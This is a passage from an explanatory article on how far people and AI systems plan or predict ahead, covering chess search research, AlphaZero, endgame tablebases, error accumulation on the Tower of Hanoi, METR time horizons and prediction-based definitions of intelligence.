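The difficulty of the position may explain much of this. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used very complex positions in *Adaptive Expert Decision Making* and found that stronger players searched much deeper than weaker ones. Some values for strong masters were ten times those in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded, as Chassy and Gobet report, that experts rely mostly on recognising patterns when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have time to think. A figure such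 as five plies therefore measures how far people looked ahead on a particular problem and doesn't show how far they could look if they had to.

A later replication, *Expertise in complex decision making* by Connors, Burns and Campitelli, tested 22 players, including six grandmasters, on two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in previous studies. Connors and colleagues still thought the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions and fitted theories based on pattern recognition.

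According to those theories, practice gives a player a large store of familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, many of which are linked to moves that tend to work. Estimates of the number a grandmaster needs range from 10,000 to 300,000. The masters in Gobet's experiment mentioned about five positions a minute, while Deep Blue examined more than seven billion a minute. Kasparov, who was a far stronger player than those masters, still won one of his six games against Deep Blue in 1997 and drew three. He could compete with a machine that was so much faster only because he didn't have to consider most of the moves it did.

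Recordings of chess players thinking aloud probably understate how much they search, because players may leave out moves that seem obvious or consider moves too quickly to mention them.

### How planning depth grows with practice

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) estimated how far ahead people plan from the moves they made instead of from what they said. In its game, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions, which leaves plenty of room to plan ahead, but it is simple enough to model.

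Their model of a human player works like a small, error-prone chess program. It scores a position by counting features such as three in a row, expands the line that currently looks best, discards unpromising moves and passes scores back by minimax. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random noise to the scores and leaves out some features. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the fitted model's search tree.

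Fitted in this way, the model correctly predicted about 41% of 40 people's moves in games that were not used to fit it. It also predicted, less exactly, how long they took over a move and where on the board they looked. The researchers had fitted the model only to the players' moves, so these other predictions are some evidence that people search in a similar way.

In the main experiment on learning, 30 people played over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, and they gained about 90 Elo points overall. Deeper planning accounted for about 36 of these points and fewer oversights for about 46. The players did not get better at weighing the features of a position. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile version of the game, estimated depth rose by about 0.01 of a step per game over their first 100 games. These users also got better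 at weighing features, perhaps because they started out worse at it.

Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned more deeply when they had more time, but did not play better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra depth.

Most estimates of depth in these experiments were between four and six steps, where a step is a move by either side. This is more than players said they planned and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that people probably have a concrete plan only for the first few moves and a looser idea of the rest. Their model also tends to keep searching after its choice is settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. The finding that depth increases with expertise is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because it holds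 whichever stopping rule the researchers use.

They also found a link between planning depth and pattern recognition. People who had practised the game were better at reconstructing its important features from memory. If experts take in these features faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so plan further ahead. On this account, recognition and search are compatible explanations of skill, a view similar to the one Gobet had reached about chess in 1998.

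Estimates from different tasks are hard to compare because researchers don't agree on what counts as a step. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path through a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice, and the researchers measured depth as the number of gems in the current plan, from one to eight. A plan for five gems may involve many more than five movements, but it doesn't have to account for an opponent, whereas five plies of chess include two or three of the opponent's moves.

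### AlphaZero and selective search

DeepMind's AlphaZero also played very strong chess, but with a more selective search. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, starting with only the rules. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

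In three minutes AlphaZero could examine about 11 million positions. If it had looked at every move, it could not have completed five plies. Instead it used a neural network to decide which moves deserved attention, with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeatedly follows a path down the tree, and at each position takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

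Here Q is the average result of earlier paths through the move, P is the probability the network gave the move before any search, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. If the network gives one untried move a probability of 40% and another 1%, the second term is 40 times larger for the more probable move. As visits to a move accumulate, that term shrinks and Q has more influence on the choice. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates who is winning, and the program updates the averages along the path. After the search, the program plays the move it has visited most.

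AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining fewer positions, but examining fewer is not always better. Stockfish's programmers later added a small neural network to its evaluation and kept its fast alpha-beta search, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's principles. With that gap, Stockfish should score about 77% against Leela, although the ratings depend partly on each program's hardware.

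### Strong play without explicit search

A network can play strong chess without a built-in search procedure. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict how good each legal move is. The network plays the move it scores highest, without working through a tree of replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which the researchers call grandmaster level.

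The network learned from Stockfish, a chess program that searches. The researchers used Stockfish to score every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. This came to about 15 billion moves and would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. The network learned to approximate these scores, even for positions that were not in its training data. Its speed during a game therefore depends on the searching Stockfish did earlier.

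A good evaluation can sometimes replace a very long search. In some positions, called fortresses, the weaker side can hold a draw because the stronger side has no way to break through. A program that only counts pieces may search dozens of plies and still score the position as winning for the stronger side. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) shows a position in which a network, without search, finds the only move that draws and correctly evaluates the position as a draw.

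It is less clear whether such networks look ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that suggests moves in an older version of Leela. They replaced its internal activity for one square at a time and measured how much its choice of move changed. The choice depended unusually strongly on the squares involved in the network's own next move after the opponent's reply. A simple program that read the network's internal activity could predict that later move with 92% accuracy. They had selected puzzles in which a strong line stood out, so the result shows look-ahead of about three plies in some positions but does not show that the network plans ahead in general.

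*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tests a later Leela network, BT4, on longer forced wins, using puzzles with checkmate in one to five moves and allowing no search. It also reports that BT4 won all five games against a human rated over 2100. Checkmate in five moves takes nine plies, but a player who finds the right first move has not necessarily worked out all nine, because a familiar pattern may be enough to suggest it. BT4 also has a fixed 15 layers, so it does the same amount of computation on every position, while a search program can keep searching when a position is hard.

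### Perfect play by lookup

Endgame tablebases are the clearest existing case of solutions known many more moves ahead than people can work out. A tablebase lists every possible position with a small number of pieces on the board and its outcome if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build it backwards. They start with all the checkmates, then mark a position as a win in one move if a player can move from it to a checkmate. Next, they mark a position as a loss if every legal move gives the opponent a win already on the list. They repeat these steps until they can add no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

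In 2012 a group at Moscow State University completed the Lomonosov tablebases, which cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. The longest forced checkmate in them takes 549 moves by the winner, or 1,097 plies. The tablebases don't use an evaluation function, so the result is certain. People cannot follow the reasoning, because often the only reason for a move is that it brings checkmate closer. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier record, less than half as long, that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than somebody who learned chess yesterday.

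Human players use stored lines too. Chassy and Gobet describe knowledge of chess openings as "compiled search", decades of analysis put into a form that players can memorise. From 76,562 games, they estimated that masters know about 100,000 opening moves. A master who plays the first twenty plies from memory may know exactly where they lead without having calculated any of them at the board.

Ranking players and programs by the number of plies they look ahead would put the tablebase above Stockfish. It would also put the class A player who calculated 23 plies in Gobet's experiment above all twelve masters, and Ruoss and colleagues' network near the bottom, because it explicitly considers only one ply. These rankings don't match playing strength, which also depends on which lines a player follows (selectivity) and how accurately the player judges the positions at the end of them (evaluation).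 A player can improve at depth, selectivity or evaluation without improving at the other two.

A program using the tablebase needs to look only one ply ahead. At each turn, it looks up the positions that its legal moves would lead to and chooses one from which the win is shortest. By repeating this, it can deliver checkmate in exactly 549 moves without representing the whole sequence. It cannot do this with eight pieces on the board, because the tablebase has no entries for those positions.

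## Can language models carry out long solutions without error?

A language model can work through a long solution one step at a time, but unlike an endgame tablebase, it has a small chance of error at each step. In tests from 2025, leading models working alone usually went wrong within the first hundred or so moves of a puzzle that needed several hundred. A system that checked every move by voting completed a version of the same puzzle with more than a million moves without error.

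### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the whole solution. If errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, the model completes n steps without error with probability p^n. Half of its runs fail by about 69 steps at p = 0.99, and by about 693 steps at p = 0.999.

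In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model gets each step right with probability p, its success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the model's single-step score but lets it complete solutions about ten times as long. Progress can therefore appear to slow on short tests while models are still getting much better at long tasks.

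The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake and that its accuracy stays constant. It therefore underestimates a model that corrects its errors and overestimates one that becomes less accurate as it goes along.

Researchers often study this problem with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The table shows how often a model would complete the shortest solution at three levels of accuracy per move.

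| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi doubles the length of the solution, which roughly squares the chance of completing it without error. One more disk lowers a 99% chance only to 98%, but it lowers a 30% chance to 9%, and a second lowers that to less than 1%. A small, constant error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability.

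### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the tower to test reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer. They chose puzzles because they could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules. Besides the tower, they used Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line, and Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In the fourth puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

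"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. It collapsed on River Crossing with only three pairs of people, which takes 11 moves, and on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24.

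As the puzzles approached this size, the models wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. His clearest point is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models wrong for failing to do something impossible. They later restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, but replied that this didn't change the result because models mostly failed with three or more pairs.

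Lawsen also argued that the models were hitting their output limits. Each move takes about ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, but a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000. A solution for eight disks, however, takes only about 2,600. Lawsen grants that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early rather than being cut off. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

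The output limit may explain some of the unfinished answers, but not the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Other experiments also suggest that the output limit isn't the main cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun of the Tower of Hanoi in which no model's answer was cut off. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled at around eight disks when it solved the puzzle in separate parts, so that it had less to write at once.

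In his other test, Lawsen asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. Several used under 5,000 tokens to write a short function that solves the tower with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use programs. They compare it to a student complaining about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. Programs for the tower are also very common, so a model may have memorised one.

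The two tests measure different abilities. Lawsen's test shows that a model can state a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, which it may have worked out or remembered. Apple's test shows whether the model can also apply a method hundreds of times without error. Neither side compared the models with people, who would probably also make mistakes if they had to write out 1,023 moves without seeing the disks.

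Accumulating errors can explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, the rate expected if it got 99.3% of moves right. The same accuracy would give a success rate of 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine, and nine is where R1 collapsed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In its experiment, models had to give only the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorised solution would be no use. Accuracy fell as the requested part got longer, in the way expected if small random errors were accumulating.

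A constant error rate doesn't explain some of Apple's other results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. On River Crossing, a success rate of 5% over 11 moves would mean that a model got only 76% of moves right, far below its accuracy on the tower. The models were probably failing to find the right moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples in training.

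Newer models still have trouble with long chains of steps when they work unaided. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, including the tower. It describes a sharp collapse in performance once a solution is too long for a model to keep track of the puzzle's state. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models each solved 3 of 100 circuit problems at a depth of 127. When the models could run code, accuracy on deep problems was 88%, counting unfinished runs as failures.

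### Carrying out a plan supplied in advance

Sinha and colleagues think the models Apple tested had the right method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong. To test execution alone, the researchers designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers name one or more of the words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, naming one and then the other takes the total from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

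The models did well on single steps but poorly on long runs. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost always got the first step right when it had to answer without reasoning first, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 turns.

Earlier errors also made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was, even though it still had all the information it needed. They call this self-conditioning and suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another. Larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have the problem, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh.

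Reasoning also allowed models to do far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed about six at most. If GPT-5's errors were independent, this implies about one error per 10,000 steps. But a model can add numbers in any order and in groups, whereas each move in the tower depends on the one before, so this error rate may not apply to other tasks.

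### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would have about one chance in 10^456 of finishing without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a complete solution using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not reason at length before answering.

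The MAKER system makes a fresh request to the model for every move. Each request contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model must output the next move and the resulting position. The request omits the rest of the history, so the model has little to process and mistakes in that history can't affect its output. The model's accuracy per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

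MAKER then corrects errors by voting. It asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer only when that answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong votes go to one alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose the model is wrong once in a thousand moves. With k = 2, voting picks a wrong move about once in a million, which gives the system only a 35% chance of completing the tower. With k = 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion, and the chance rises to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. The lead k that MAKER requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which makes much longer tasks practical.

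Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long answers and answers in the wrong format often came from muddled reasoning, so MAKER threw these away and asked again. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. If the model's most likely answer had been wrong at even one position, more votes would have made the error more certain.

MAKER shows that a system can get a reliable result from unreliable steps when it can check each one. This isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 mini can plan a million moves ahead, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves themselves. They say they did this to study execution separately from insight. A research project would be much harder to run this way because it has no list of small steps prepared in advance, and the right next step is often unclear.

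### Planning, execution and prediction

A long solution can involve three abilities: finding a plan, executing it, and predicting where it leads. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, finding a plan means working out how to solve the puzzle. Someone executing a plan follows written instructions to move the wooden disks, and can look at the pegs after each move. Predicting means saying where all the disks will be after, for example, 500 moves, without touching them.

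Apple's test combined all three, because the models had to write their moves without a board to look at. Giving the models the method removed the need to plan, but they still had to keep track of the disks. MAKER's model has to predict the result of only one move at a time. In *LEAD* (2026), which uses Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the model reports both its move and the resulting position, so the researchers can see whether it chose a wrong move or misjudged the result of a right one.

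Predicting a distant step correctly doesn't always require working through the steps before it. In the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, the number of times a move's number must be halved to become odd determines which disk moves. If the number is already odd, the smallest disk moves. If it takes one halving, the second smallest moves, and so on. The number 479,806 becomes odd after one halving, so that move is made with the second-smallest disk. Anyone who knows the rule can predict this in seconds without working out the earlier moves.

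Other puzzles offer a better test of look-ahead. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, includes 340 versions of the Tower of London, in which the solver must rearrange coloured balls on three pegs. The solver must find the shortest solution, which takes between one and seven moves. A move that looks helpful may make the solution longer, so the solver has to consider what follows. In a later test, reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra did much better on all the puzzle tasks. This is evidence of improvement at short look-ahead, but it doesn't show that models can plan hundreds of moves.

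Prediction is harder in a physical setting. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that simulates chains of events in a three-dimensional world, where each event has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for chains of 13 steps was about a fifth of its score for short chains. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell by a similar amount when it used Anthropic's programming harness, Claude Code. Astra's score fell much less when it used OpenAI's Codex CLI, so part of the weakness depends on the harness.

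Models can also produce a good plan and fail to follow it. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulation in which models run a company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out sensible rules but did not follow them, and went bankrupt in two of three runs. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 avoided bankruptcy in all three. *KellyBench* (2026), in which models try to beat a betting market over a season, describes models that proposed promising strategies but never checked whether their code implemented them. One recognised that its command was broken but kept sending it. These errors differ from a random slip in the tower because a model could have caught them by comparing its actions with its plan.

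### METR's time horizons

Most work isn't divided into countable moves, so the research group METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains that METR then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

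A horizon of 12 hours therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model itself may need much less time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's values for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

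| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours |

METR at first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

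The highest values are very uncertain. METR warned that the tasks it had when it tested Mythos Preview could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. To find where a model begins to fail, METR needs enough tasks that the model can't solve, and the best models were solving some of the hardest ones. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which METR had left out, and this raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model.

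Even if the trend in hours is accurate, difficulty may not rise steadily with it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

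A horizon also depends on the kind of task. A person making one move a second without rest would need 12 days to solve the 20-disk tower, so MAKER has a horizon of at least 12 days, but only on that puzzle. When Astra did not write out its reasoning, its horizon on the tasks in *Think Fast* was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Neither figure can be compared with METR's.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard. He argues that the main problem with these models is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. If a model failed at a constant rate for every hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, a 95% horizon of 70 minutes and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. METR's tasks don't follow this pattern exactly, but its graph for 80% success also shows much shorter horizons. The rate of improvement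 is similar at 50% and 80%.

The 50% standard is still useful for comparing models. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need hundreds of attempts and almost no mistakes in its scoring. A user who can easily check the result may also be satisfied with a model that succeeds half the time, because four independent attempts would include at least one success 94% of the time. Repeated attempts don't help if the model fails the same tasks every time, or if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

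Other benchmarks also show that long tasks remain difficult. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of computer tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those that took 137 to 163 minutes. The models often completed part of a task, and GPT-5.5 earned about half of the available credit for partial progress. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the newer GPT-6 Astra fully solved 37 of 77 long tasks.

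Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unlike real work because a program can score them, they don't involve other people or AI systems, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also thinks the group that supplied the human times was too small and unrepresentative. Marcus adds that success in software doesn't show that a model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot.

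*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR broadened its tests in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. One of these was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Voting and automatic checks reduce errors on long tasks, but they are harder to use on work like this because they need a right answer that most attempts can find or that a program can recognise.

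## Does predicting further ahead than people can show general intelligence?

Predicting further ahead than people can is not enough to show general intelligence, because a system may do it using more precise measurements, a stored table of answers, or a rule that somebody else supplied. The evidence would be much stronger if a system did it in many unfamiliar settings, after working out for itself how each one behaved. No established benchmark appears to score how many steps ahead a system can predict. The nearest tests measure how well systems find the rule behind a sequence.

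The strongest argument for this test starts from the claim that intelligence is largely the ability to predict. Choosing a chess move, a route or an investment means choosing among predicted outcomes, and predictions that stay accurate further ahead reveal more pitfalls. An examiner can also count the steps predicted correctly, so a system that gets 50 right scores higher than one that gets 20. This count can keep rising after a machine passes the best human, whereas an exam score stops at 100%.

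### Prediction as a definition of intelligence

Chen (2026) looks for a definition of intelligence that would allow fair comparisons between people and machines in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Chen considers six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Chen judges them by criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought a good scientific definition should stay close to a word's ordinary meaning, use exact terms, help scientists find laws, and be simple. Chen's own definition builds on prediction.

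The main argument for prediction is that it explains how an intelligent agent achieves its goals, which many theories leave out. An agent that predicts can work out what each action would lead to, choose the best one, and correct itself when events turn out differently. In Chen's example, a student allows 30 minutes to walk to school, notices after 20 minutes that she is only halfway there, predicts she will be late, and starts to run. An agent that couldn't predict the results of its actions would have to choose among them at random.

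Chen reports that David Gamez went further in 2025 and treated an AI system's output as its prediction. For a system with a single goal, predicting accurately and achieving the goal are then the same thing. Gamez also points to IQ tests such as Raven's matrices, in which a person sees two sequences of shapes and has to complete a third. People who predict well should therefore tend to get high IQ scores. But these puzzles usually have one missing shape, so they support a link between intelligence and predicting the next item but are no evidence that intelligent people can predict 50 items ahead.

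Chen argues that prediction alone is not enough to define intelligence. If it were, two people who both predict rain would be equally intelligent even if only one brings an umbrella. Weather and earthquake forecasting systems would also count as intelligent. Chen instead proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

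The extra condition excludes a weather model that does nothing with its forecasts, but not narrow systems in general. A chess program predicts its opponent's replies and benefits by winning. An endgame tablebase does this perfectly, in a few cases more than a thousand plies ahead. To exclude these systems, the definition must also require breadth.

Gamez combines a system's results by adding them up over all environments. Chen objects that nobody can list every environment, so any actual total will be biased towards the ones the examiner included. Adding up prediction depths can also favour a narrower system. If one system predicts 1,000 steps ahead in one environment and one step ahead in nine others, while another predicts 50 steps ahead in all ten, the totals are 1,009 and 500, so the narrower system wins. Their median depths, 1 and 50, are a much better guide to which is more general.

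### Predicting by finding a short rule

Prediction is closely related to compression. The instruction "repeat 01 half a million times" describes a million alternating digits in much less space than the digits themselves take up. Anyone who finds this rule can predict further digits by continuing the pattern. Such a rule may not show up as a statistical pattern. The digits of π look random, but a short program can generate them.

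The algorithmic complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can calculate this for every sequence, so researchers have to estimate it. In *SuperARC* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues based a test of AI systems on such estimates. They ran a very large number of small programs and recorded how often each output appeared. An output that many small programs produce is probably simple. They cut longer sequences into blocks, added up the estimates for each distinct block, and added a small amount for repeats.

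For the main test, they gave language models 100 short sequences of 0s and 1s and told them to find a formula that would reproduce each one. A model could simply copy out the sequence, list the positions of the 1s, or find a rule that generates the digits. For 0101010101, these answers might be "print 0101010101", "put a 1 in places 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10", and "repeat 01 five times". The score is

a × R + b × L/10 + c × C/100.

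R, L and C are the shares of sequences that the model reproduced exactly with a rule, a list of positions and a copy, respectively. The factors a, b and c lie between 0 and 1 and rise as the answers get simpler relative to the sequences. GPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence by listing positions, with b = 0.419, so it scored 0.042.

| System | Rule | List of positions | Copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
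| Researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

The perfect score in the top row is a target rather than an independent result. The researchers say their method excels "by design", and they also used it to measure how simple the models' answers were.

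Newer models often did worse than older ones. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that models can improve on tests written for people while getting worse at finding rules. The scoring allows another explanation, because a model that looks for a rule and makes a mistake gets less credit than one that never looks for a rule. GPT-5.2 scored zero, but it can certainly copy a short string of digits, which would have matched DeepSeek's 0.007. Its zero must therefore partly reflect how it responded to a deliberately bare prompt.

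The scoring also gives little credit for sequences without a rule. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, notes that only a few strings have a description shorter than themselves. For the rest, copying is about the best anyone can do, but it earns at most a hundredth of full credit.

Models did better on sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think this is because the models had seen many of these sequences in training. For example, a model that recognises the start of the Fibonacci sequence can recall the formula. The researchers therefore left whole-number sequences out of the main score.

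Another experiment came closer to measuring depth. Three forecasting models, Chronos, TimeGPT-1 and Lag-Llama, had to predict the last 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of each number sequence. Their accuracy fell as the sequences became more complex. The models also predicted the final digit of sequences of 0s and 1s, where a random guess is right half the time. On the simple sequences, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time and the other two barely 50%.

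Hiding more of a sequence makes the task harder mainly because it leaves less evidence for finding the rule. Once a solver knows the rule of an alternating sequence, it can predict the millionth digit as easily as the tenth. The experiment therefore mostly tests how much a system can infer from little evidence.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that a system could excel at SuperARC without common sense, social intelligence or goal-directed behaviour, and they do not claim that a high score would be sufficient for general intelligence. They also don't expect people to do well on their prediction tasks, although they think people could in principle solve them with unlimited time.

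### Paths between problems and solutions

Andy Williams's *A Model for Artificial General Intelligence* defines general intelligence without relying on sequences. It describes thinking as movement through a space of concepts. A problem is a gap between two concepts, and a solution is a path of reasoning that connects them. A general system could potentially get from any problem in the space to any solution in it, while a narrow system can follow only particular paths.

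A general system in this model also chooses which problems to work on. Williams imagines a program that sets out to break a code even though it predicts the work will take 50,000 years. The program will have stopped running long before then, and nobody will be left to care about the answer. A system with general intelligence would recognise this and do something else.

Williams gives no procedure for testing whether a system has this ability, no measure of distance between concepts, and no results. Nobody could check every path, since even 1,000 concepts form 999,000 pairs of starting point and destination. The length of a path is also arbitrary until someone defines a step, since a mathematician might count solving a quadratic equation as one step and a beginner might count it as ten. The model does show that generality depends on how many destinations a system can reach, so a system that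 could go a million steps along one path and nowhere else would still be narrow.

### Limits set by chaos

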